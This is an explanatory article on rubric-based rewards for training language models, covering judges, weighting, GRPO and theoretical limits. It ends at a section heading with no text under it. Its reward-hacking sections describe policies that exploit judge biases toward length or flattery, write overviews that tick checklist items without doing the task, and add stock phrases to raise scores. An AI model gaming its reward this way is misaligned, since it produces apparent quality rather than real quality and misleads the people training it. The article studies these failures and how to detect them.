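# Rubric-based rewards for training language models on open-ended tasks

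## Why open-ended tasks need a different kind of reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by having a second model, the *judge*, grade each answer against a written list of *criteria*, called a *rubric*. The grade serves as the training reward. Since 2025, developers have used this method for tasks that have no single right answer, such as medical advice and creative writing. The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rubric in that field turns an implicit sense of quality into explicit criteria that other markers can apply with the same result.

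Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model being trained, called the *policy*, usually writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds of steps. Training reinforces whatever raised the score, regardless of why it did, so the result depends heavily on where the score comes from.

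### Pass/fail checks

The most dependable source of reward is a program that checks whether an answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical arrangement. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For competition programming, a compiler evaluated the code. Answers that pass such a *pass/fail check* earn the reward, and the rest earn nothing. This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

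These checks are attractive because a policy has few ways to cheat them. Eloquent prose does not make a broken program pass its tests, and the company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites resistance to manipulation as the reason for using rules wherever possible. The checks still need careful design. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, a more forgiving method of extracting the final answer sometimes raised scores on competition mathematics by up to 10 points, with no change in the models. A check also covers little of what makes an answer good. A correct final number earns the same reward whether the derivation is clear or muddled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the notion of quality in such rewards as usually narrow, even where they work.

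Most requests to a language model can't be checked this way. The medical training set built for *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) includes a question about a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm the patient. A program that searched for "150" would reward a lucky guess with no explanation and fail a careful answer that gave a range. It would also miss the reasoning and the warning, which account for much of a good answer's value. Other tasks, such as writing a short story, have no number to search for.

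### Reward models and single scores

For such tasks, developers long relied on a *reward model*. People pick the better of two answers, and a separate network learns from many such choices to give any answer one overall score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that score as the reward. DeepSeek-V3's developers used rules for mathematics and code, and a reward model for questions without a definitive answer, such as requests for creative writing.

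A reward model learns its annotators' preferences, including unhelpful ones. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that listed a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference often means relabelling old data or collecting new data. Reward models also tend to learn surface features that correlate with approval, such as answer length and formatting quirks (Gunjal and colleagues). A policy can then raise its score by writing longer and more polished answers that are no more correct. DeepSeek-R1's developers chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

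A cheaper substitute for human comparisons is to ask a capable general-purpose model to judge each response with a rating, say from 1 to 10. This rating is called a *Likert score*, after the rating scales in questionnaires. It needs no new data, but it reflects the judge's biases. Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists several, including a preference for longer answers and for text that the judge itself produced. A single number is also hard to inspect, since a 7 out of 10 doesn't show what earned or lost points, and the judge has to decide each time which qualities count.

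Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they give a rating that requires applying a long policy all at once. Rubrics are largely based on the idea that a developer can get more accurate scores from the same judge by splitting a question into narrower ones, which is true if this observation holds generally.

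### From written principles to rubrics

Researchers were steering models with written criteria some years before rubrics came into use. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of such labels, too many for anyone to read and summarize. They wrote 16 short principles instead. For each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, a model compared two candidate answers against one randomly drawn principle and chose the one that fitted it better. A reward model trained on these choices then supplied the reward.

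Crowdworkers judged the assistant less harmful after training with this method, but the same paper also reports an early example of a problem that later work would study. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases to most of its replies to hostile prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". That phrase probably fits a principle about being kind, but it does little to help someone who has asked whether terrorism can be justified.

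Constitutional principles are general and leave the model to decide what "harmful" means in a given case. Mu and colleagues made the criteria narrower by splitting OpenAI's safety policy into yes/no propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply uses judgmental language". A model estimated how likely each proposition was to be true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model. On answers they had labelled by hand, mean accuracy rose from about 44% for the smallest grading model to about 94% for the largest.

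These propositions still applied to whole classes of request. Lists written for individual prompts came next, first in evaluation. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench to evaluate AI models* reports that the company built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. According to the trade outlet HLTH (2025), the physicians cover 26 specialties and 49 languages between them. One motive was that older medical tests had become too easy for models. Ethan Goh of Stanford wrote in a LinkedIn post, which Fierce Healthcare quotes, that models were scoring close to 100% on multiple-choice questions, many of them taken from doctors' exams.

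HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, some synthetic and some from people who were trying to trip models up. The conversations run over several turns, involve laypeople and clinicians, and fall into seven themes, such as emergencies and handling uncertainty. The model being tested answers the user's last message. Each conversation has its own physician-written rubric, and the rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, about ten per conversation. A grading model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a subset of 1,000 harder examples, which leaves more room to distinguish strong models.

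Some criteria add points, for example when an answer advises the user to see a healthcare professional, and others subtract them, for example when an answer lists a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the criteria with the help of a language model. They found that about 76% of the weight was *presence-based*, meaning it rewards an answer for containing something, and about 22% was *absence-based*, meaning it requires the answer to be free of some fault. Some imbalance of this kind is to be expected, even from physicians, because it is far easier to list what a good answer should include than to foresee all the ways an answer might go wrong.

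HealthBench was designed to evaluate finished models, but two papers from July 2025 used the same kind of list for training. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of roughly 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, mostly with a reference answer to work from. A judge used these criteria to grade answers from the model being trained. The grades served as rewards for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that reinforces answers that score above the average for their prompt.

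*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), from researchers at Apple, took a less direct approach. The team generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions and had a judge score two answers to each instruction, item by item. The policy was then trained to imitate the higher-scoring answer and avoid the other. These ranked pairs were fixed, so the judge never scored the new answers the policy produced during training. Both teams reported gains over training on a judge's single score. Both trained versions of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters, a small model by current standards, so neither result shows how a much larger policy would respond.

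Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object and place all this work on a spectrum by how much the criteria depend on the prompt. A criterion about one patient's bicarbonate dose can be far more exact than a principle about being wise and polite. But criteria this specific require thousands of separate lists, written more often by a model than by a person, and nobody is likely to read them all.

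### Reward hacking and its two sources in a rubric

In the checklist team's first experiments, policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response the user had asked for instead of the response itself. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist without doing the task. To fix this, the team added the same requirement for every instruction, that the answer address the request directly and without off-topic material.

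This is *reward hacking*: the training score goes up while real quality stalls or falls. The score that training maximises is the *proxy reward*, so called because it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the relation between the two in one line:

$$J(x, y, \mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

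Here $J$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under rubric $\mathcal{R}$, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality. $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as higher scores for long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random error tends to average out over many answers, but bias does not, because the policy can learn to write whatever triggers it. On this definition, reward hacking is training that raises $B$ instead of $r_{\text{true}}$.

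Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot be measured directly, researchers estimate it with a *reference score*, which comes from stronger or independent judges who grade the same answers but whose grades are not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger model from a different family both grade the current policy's answers to a set of test prompts every 20 training steps. A constant gap between their scores can arise because one judge is more generous, but a gap that widens during training is a sign of hacking. The stronger judge is still a model, though, and may share weaknesses with the first that this comparison would not reveal.

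Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two places where a rubric reward can go wrong, and the bicarbonate question illustrates both. One of the seven criteria in its rubric requires the answer to explain why the doctor corrects only part of the deficit at first. Suppose that an answer recommends 150 milliequivalents without giving a reason, but the judge supplies the reason from its own knowledge and marks the criterion as met. Giving credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet is *judge error*.

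Suppose another answer meets all seven criteria but also says, wrongly, that bicarbonate raises blood potassium. No criterion covers whether the rest of the answer is true, so even a perfect judge would give it full marks. The rubric is *incomplete*, meaning that it omits something that matters.

The two faults need different tests. A stronger judge using the same rubric will catch many of the first judge's errors, and the comparison in *Rubric Dropout* measures these. The stronger judge cannot detect what the rubric omits, because both judges use the same criteria. To find omissions, someone has to assess the answers without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did by asking a panel of models for an overall comparison.

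As Gunjal and colleagues point out, a pass/fail check is a rubric with a single criterion. A program applies it with very little error, but it omits nearly everything else a reader might care about. A longer rubric can cover much more of the intent behind a request, but it depends on a fallible judge and gives the policy a list of items to satisfy one by one. The central question is whether longer rubrics train models to do what people want better than pass/fail checks do, or mostly change how models game the reward.

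## How a rubric is turned into a reward, step by step

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so a written rubric has to be converted into a score. The process has five steps: an expert or a model writes the criteria, each criterion gets a weight, a judge marks the answer, a formula combines the marks into a reward, and a training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy. Most of these steps involve choices that change which answers training reinforces, but a few choices that look important make no difference once the training algorithm has processed the scores.

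### Writing the criteria

Expert-written criteria, like those in HealthBench, put professional judgement directly into the rubric. But Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that human-written rubrics are expensive and hard to produce for large datasets. Training often uses tens of thousands of prompts, so most researchers have a model write the rubrics.

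Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the medical rubrics and o3-mini to write the scientific ones, both working from reference answers. They told the models to make each criterion self-contained, so that a reader with no expertise could check it without looking anything up. For a question about kidney stones, for example, a criterion should name the exact type of scan that the answer has to recommend. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the instructed minimum of 7.

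The reference answer supplies the facts. A model that writes a rubric from the question alone has to work out the right answer itself, and any mistake it makes becomes a requirement. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also describes rubric drift, where criteria become generic or no longer fit the answers that models actually write. Gunjal and colleagues also got weaker policies from rubrics written without a reference. But a reference answer ties the rubric to one way of answering. The bicarbonate rubric requires a dose of about 150 milliequivalents because the reference answer gives that figure. If the figure were wrong, the rubric would penalise every answer that gave the correct dose.

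Facts can come from documents as well as from reference answers. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, derives its rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Its judge also receives supporting material that the policy never receives, so it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training to check a technical claim.

Xu and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics, instead of only prompting one, using pairs of answers for which they already knew the preferred one. The rubric writer proposes criteria, a judge uses them to choose between the two answers, and the rubric writer earns a reward if the choice matches the known preference. The judge trains on the same signal, and each model is held fixed while the other learns. Rewarding rubrics for leading the judge to the preferred answer makes them easy to optimise, but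 it also brings back a weakness of reward models. If the people who labelled the pairs liked long answers, criteria that favour length would do well.

All these methods can finish the rubric before the policy starts training, and so before anyone has seen the answers it will grade. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead describes a method that derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers.

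### Generating rubrics in bulk

Li and colleagues built RubricHub, a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Medicine and science each make up 27% of the dataset, followed by instruction following (21%) and writing (16%), and the rest is general chat. Models wrote all the criteria in a three-stage pipeline.

In the first stage, a model receives the prompt, a reference answer and a set of principles for good rubrics, such as that each criterion should test a single thing and that criteria should not overlap. In the second stage, the pipeline collects rubrics for the same prompt from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and merges them to include requirements that any one model might miss.

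The third stage makes the rubric harder. A model compares two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria, ideally ones that the better answer meets and the weaker one fails. For example, a criterion that code be correct might become one that it handle a particular edge case within a set running time. Strong models would otherwise meet nearly every criterion, and their scores would hardly differ. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about 0.6 out of 1 on the stricter rubrics. Each of the three stages also improved the policies that Li and colleagues trained on the rubrics.

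The resulting rubrics are long, averaging more than 30 criteria for medical and writing prompts. In one medical example, a person recovering from ankle surgery asks why their foot turns red when they put it on the floor. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining how gravity affects blood flow, 8 for connecting the redness to the surgery and the cast, 6 for noting that a cast weakens the muscles that pump blood back, and 5 for mentioning the nerves that control blood vessels. Several more criteria follow. Each is reasonable by itself, but an answer that met them all would be much longer than the question seems to call for.

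Some of the length comes from duplication. The instructions for merging rubrics allow the model to combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and give "code compiles" and "code compiles without warnings" as an example of two that should stay separate. Any answer that meets the second also meets the first, so it earns points twice for much the same property. This seems to conflict with the principle that criteria shouldn't overlap.

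The same problem appears outside RubricHub. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined rubrics that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote during its own training. Depending on the stage of training, between 16% and 28% of them contained a pair of criteria where meeting one largely guaranteed meeting the other. Such overlap gives some qualities unintended extra weight.

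Once the rubrics exist, other researchers can reuse them without the reference answers. Training in *RISE-RL* (2026), for instance, uses 86,355 prompts from RubricHub and requires only each prompt, its rubric and a judge.

### Setting the weights

Gunjal and colleagues had the model that wrote the rubrics sort criteria into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall (a common mistake or omission). The model also proposed a number for each criterion, from 1 to 5 for the first three categories and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. For training with a weighted sum, the researchers ignored these numbers and chose one weight per category by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. RubricHub instead uses weights that the models assign directly, as whole numbers from 0 to 10. When it merges two criteria with different weights, it keeps the higher weight.

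A weighted sum can make failing one criterion decisive only if that criterion's weight exceeds all the others combined. The instructions from Gunjal and colleagues define an "essential" criterion as one an answer must meet to be valid. But an answer that misses it loses only 1.0 points, and can gain 1.4 by meeting two "important" criteria.

### Marking the answer

The judge usually gives each criterion a yes or a no. In RubricHub's setup, it receives the conversation and a single criterion, writes a short explanation, and then states whether the answer meets the criterion. Under the judge's instructions, an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion but does not have to include any examples the criterion lists. An answer that mentions cramps as a side effect of iron tablets can therefore meet a criterion that lists "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". Ordinary programs check requirements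 such as word counts and formats, so a rubric can combine these pass/fail checks with criteria that need a judge.

When a judge marks criteria one at a time, the number of requests grows with the number of criteria, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. RubricHub's developers sampled 8 answers per prompt, so a rubric with 30 criteria needs 240 marks each time the prompt comes up in training. The judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reads the whole rubric at once and returns a list of verdicts, so it needs only one request per answer.

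Time and money also limit how good a judge researchers can use. Li and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b partly because Qwen3-235B took several times as long to respond. Cheaper judges can be much less reliable. The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues tested wrongly credited between 4% and 37% of medical criteria, measured against a panel of stronger models.

### Combining the marks

The most common method adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues call this *explicit aggregation*:

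$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $k$ is the number of criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. With positive weights, the reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1.

A pass/fail check is the case where $k = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and a program computes $c_1$. The formula then reduces to $r = c_1$.

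Faults need separate treatment. A criterion such as "recommends an unsafe dose" should lower the score when it is true of the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues give such criteria negative weights and award the points to answers that avoid the fault:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j \, c_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} |w_j| \, (1 - c_j)}{\sum_{j} |w_j|}$$

HealthBench instead subtracts points for faults and divides the total by the sum of only the positive weights, so an answer with enough faults can score below zero.

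Another option is to reword negative criteria as positive ones. Gunjal and colleagues did this for training, using criteria such as "the response avoids misinformation" and giving them positive weights. Li and colleagues left penalties out altogether. They found that a policy trained without penalties scored higher on HealthBench (66.2 against 63.2), and attributed this to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Such criteria are easy to misjudge because the judge has to answer "yes, met" when a response does something bad. But dropping penalties also makes a rubric more likely to be incomplete.

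*Implicit aggregation* leaves the arithmetic to the judge. It reads the prompt, the answer and the full rubric, and returns one overall rating:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x, y) = f(x, y, \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k})$$

where $f$ is the judge and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the criteria with their category labels. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. This is still a Likert score, but one guided by a rubric. It needs only one request per answer and no hand-chosen weights, and it gave them their best results overall. A judge is also free to treat a dangerous dose as decisive, which a weighted sum can't do. But the rating is as hard to inspect as any other single score, and a ten-point scale allows only ten different rewards, which makes ties more likely.

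Some researchers replace each yes/no mark with the judge's estimated probability that the answer meets the criterion, which should preserve some of the judge's uncertainty. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), confident judges give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the result is nearly the same as a yes/no mark. Yazdani and colleagues combine the marks with a statistical model from educational testing. It treats the whole pattern of marks as evidence about the answer's quality rather than adding up points, much as an examiner might learn more from a correct answer to a hard question than to an easy one.

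Xu and colleagues use a judge that applies the rubric to compare each sampled answer with a baseline answer from the same policy, rather than scoring each answer alone. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the judge makes the comparison twice, with the order swapped. The sampled answer scores 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both.

### A worked example

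The bicarbonate question from the previous section shows how these choices interact. Its rubric has seven criteria and, with the category weights applied, a maximum score of 5.3 points. The two answers below and their scores are invented for illustration.

The safe answer is short. It recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours and explains that the doctor should correct only part of the deficit at first, because rapid overcorrection can harm the patient. The unsafe answer restates the patient's weight and blood values, notes that a base deficit of 40 means severe acidosis, applies the formula to get 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, and recommends giving all 780 milliequivalents.

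| Criterion | Weight | Safe answer | Unsafe answer, strict judge | Unsafe answer, lax judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why correction is partial at first (important) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation steps, then the adjusted dose (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
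| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe and needing caution (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection (pitfall, reworded) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Points out of 5.3** | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| **Reward** | | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

A strict judge ranks the answers correctly. The unsafe answer shows its calculation but never adjusts the dose, and it calls the acidosis severe but doesn't advise caution, so it fails both criteria. A lax judge gives it credit for both because it gets half of each right. These two grading errors add only 1.0 points in total, but that is enough to put the unsafe answer ahead.

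A pass/fail check for a dose of about 150 milliequivalents gives the safe answer 1 and the unsafe answer 0. This ranks them correctly, and a lenient reading can't change that. But the check gives no credit for reasoning, so the bare answer "150 milliequivalents over four hours" would also earn 1. The rubric gives that bare answer 1.0 out of 5.3, or 0.19. A low score is reasonable for an answer with no explanation, but this one is lower than the unsafe answer's score even when the judge is strict.

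The last criterion accounts for much of the strict judge's ranking. It overlaps with the third, so a single sentence about the danger of overcorrection earns the safe answer 1.6 of its 2.6 points. A criterion's wording also has to match the sign of its weight. The published rubric phrases the last criterion as a fault ("Does not mention the risks...") with a weight of −1. If a developer kept that phrasing but used the positive weight of 0.9, the unsafe answer would earn the points for omitting the warning. The two rewards would swap, to 0.49 for the unsafe answer and 0.32 for the safe one.

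The size of the weights matters too. The rubric writer originally assigned 5 to each essential criterion, 4, 3 and 3 to the important ones, 2 to the optional one and −1 to the pitfall. With these weights and the formula from Mahmoud and colleagues, the safe answer scores 10/23, or 0.43, and the unsafe one 8/23, or 0.35. The safe answer still scores higher, but the gap is half as large because the warning counts for so little. A lax judge would give the unsafe answer 13/23, or 0.57.

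### Turning scores into updates with GRPO

Rubric scores can serve as the reward in many reinforcement learning algorithms. Most of the work described here uses GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of $G$ answers: 64 in that paper, and 16 in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

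$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the *advantage* of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Answers with rewards above the group average get a positive advantage and become more probable, while those below it become less probable. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero. GRPO therefore only compares answers with others from the same policy. Even in a group of excellent answers, it makes the ones slightly below average less probable.

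Suppose the policy samples four answers to the bicarbonate question, two like the safe answer and two like the unsafe one. With a strict judge, the safe answers get a reward of 0.49 and an advantage of +1, while the unsafe ones get 0.32 and −1. With a lax judge, the unsafe answers score 0.51 and the signs of the advantages reverse. The gap in reward is only 0.02 with the lax judge, compared with 0.17 with the strict one, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages equally large. In a group with more varied scores, a gap of 0.02 would produce a much smaller difference in advantage.

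This normalisation also makes some of the differences between reward formulas irrelevant. The same rubric applies to every answer in a group, so dividing all their scores by the total weight doesn't change the advantages, because the factor cancels from the top and bottom of the formula. Adding a constant to every score has no effect either. Crediting answers that avoid a fault therefore produces the same advantages as subtracting points from answers that commit it, since the two sets of scores differ only by a constant and a factor. This no longer holds if a developer raises all negative scores to zero, because a bad answer and a terrible one can then tie.

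GRPO then uses the advantage to compute a value for each token (a word or word fragment) of answer $i$:

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Training pushes this ratio up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a small range, usually 20% either way, in one update. GRPO averages the resulting values over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. It then subtracts a penalty, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, for drifting away from a reference model, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the result across prompts.

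Li and colleagues trained on RubricHub with a variant of GRPO from *DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They followed its recommendation to leave out the drift penalty, but kept a penalty for very long answers. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long mathematical reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. But it rewarded only correct final answers, to avoid the reward hacking that learned reward models suffer from. A rubric judge is easier to exploit than a check on a number, so the case for leaving out the drift penalty is weaker with rubric rewards.

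Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned the points. *CriPO* (2026) describes two resulting problems, and both occur in the four-answer example with the strict judge. First, only the unsafe answers apply the dose formula, which the rubric treats as essential. Their advantage is negative, so the update discourages both the formula and the dangerous dose. Second, none of the four answers interprets the base deficit as a reason for caution. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in a sample, so the update does not encourage the model to meet that criterion.

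### When all answers score the same

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every $r_i$ equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt's rewards. With pass/fail checks, this happens whenever all the answers pass or all fail. The DAPO algorithm discards such prompts and samples more until the batch contains only groups with mixed results.

Ties remain common even though rubrics give partial credit, which should make them rarer. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that alternated on a fixed schedule between answering prompts and improving its own rubrics. They tested it at intervals on 100 prompts. In 27% to 32% of groups, every answer got the same reward at each test up to step 800, and this rose to 44% at step 1,000. The answers in a tied group may be nearly the same, or they may differ in ways the rubric misses. Chen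 and colleagues' own method tells these cases apart by measuring how varied the answers are, and uses the varied but tied groups to train the rubric writer. About a quarter of groups still tied, mostly because all the answers scored high. Harder criteria, like those from RubricHub's third stage, are meant to prevent this.

Partial credit has the most influence when no sampled answer is right. Suppose every answer to the bicarbonate question recommends 780 milliequivalents. A pass/fail check gives them all 0, so the prompt has no effect on training. A rubric can still give them different scores. If one answer mentions the risk of overcorrection, training reinforces the warning, which might eventually lead the policy to a safer dose. If none does, the answer that shows its working most fully gets the highest score, and the policy learns to present the dangerous dose more convincingly.

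## What theory says about grading by a finite list of criteria

The simplest theoretical argument for rubrics is that partial credit lets a policy learn from groups of answers that would all fail a pass/fail check. If a policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers, all eight fail in about 92% of groups. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that training is slow when a reward varies little across a policy's answers, even if the reward is perfectly accurate, and that a less accurate reward that varies more can raise true quality faster. The variance also depends on the policy, since the same reward model can give one policy's answers very different scores and another's nearly identical ones.

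GRPO's rescaling removes part of this problem, and a rubric breaks many of the exact ties that remain. Random scores would also break ties, so partial credit helps only if the answers that earn more of it tend to be closer to a good answer. Only experiments can show whether they are.

### Many narrow judgements instead of one broad one

Rubrics also rest on Mu and colleagues' observation that judges answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, work out when many narrow verdicts add up to a reliable preference between two answers. They treat each criterion as a vote and make two assumptions: every criterion favours the better answer more often than the worse one, and the criteria's errors are not too strongly correlated. The chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong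 answer then has an upper bound:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j \mu_j\right)^2}{V}\right)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $\mu_j$ is how much more often its vote is correct than incorrect. $V$ measures the variance of the combined errors. Adding good criteria increases the numerator faster than the denominator, so the bound shrinks, but correlated errors limit the benefit. If the criteria are equally reliable and each pair's errors have correlation 0.3, then 30 criteria provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above about 3.3. A long rubric of overlapping criteria may therefore be little better than a short one.

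The assumption that each criterion favours the better answer can also fail. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a test set covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics written from the prompt alone. Guessing would be right half the time, so either many criteria favoured the worse answer or many pairs tied. Accuracy rose to 66.8% when the rubric writer could see sample answers, and to 73.3% with their full method, which splits broad criteria, removes redundant ones and gives correlated ones less weight.

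The bound also applies only to a fixed set of answers, whereas training keeps changing them. One judge usually marks every criterion, so if the policy learns a style that the judge scores too highly, the judge can make errors on many criteria at once. Errors that were nearly independent before training could then become strongly correlated.

### Every list misses some possible goal

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a limit that applies even if the judge makes no mistakes. They represent each criterion as a function $c_i$ that gives a number to every pair of prompt and answer, and true quality as another such function, $R$. For any finite set of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$, they show that some $R$ exists for which

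$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i - \beta\right)^2\right] = \text{Var}(R)$$

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any weights $\alpha_i$ and constant $\beta$ can achieve. The right side is the error from guessing the average quality for every answer. For this $R$, the rubric score has no correlation with true quality, whatever the weights.

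The proof is geometric. Each function, minus its average, can be pictured as an arrow, with uncorrelated functions at right angles. The arrows for $n$ criteria, combined in any proportions, cover at most $n$ dimensions. The space of possible rewards has more dimensions than that, so it contains an arrow at right angles to all of them, just as a vertical arrow is at right angles to every arrow drawn on a tabletop.

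Suppose, for example, that one criterion checks whether an answer diagnoses a bacterial infection, and another checks whether it recommends antibiotics. Suppose also that all four combinations are equally common, and that an answer is good exactly when its treatment matches its diagnosis. Half of the answers that diagnose a bacterial infection are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of recommending antibiotics, so no weighted sum of the two criteria predicts quality. But a judge who read both verdicts together could predict it perfectly. The theorem covers only weighted sums, and does not rule out other ways of combining the same verdicts.

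It also proves less about real rubrics than it might seem to, because the proof defines the true reward after the criteria are fixed, and that reward need not resemble anything a person would want. Gupta and colleagues present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how well such criteria perform in practice.

*CARMO*'s solution is to write new criteria for each prompt, but the theorem still applies. We can treat the first criterion from every prompt's rubric as a single criterion $c_1$, the second as $c_2$, and so on. Each $c_i$ still gives a number to every pair of prompt and answer, even though its wording changes with the prompt, so the same proof holds. New criteria probably do make the rubric less likely to miss something people care about. However, the theorem does not address likelihood, and *CARMO* offers the advantage of adaptive criteria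 only as an informal conjecture. A companion theorem shows that relevant criteria predict quality better than a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones, but it assumes that CARMO's criteria are all relevant, which is the point in dispute.

The survey by Chen and colleagues cites the theorem both as confirmation that single scores must fail and as a fundamental limit on rubrics. The theorem can't favour single scores or rubrics over the other, because a single score is a list with one entry. The survey also infers that a fixed rubric's chance of matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. That inference would require a probability distribution over true rewards, which the proof doesn't include.

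### What happens when a policy optimises an incomplete list

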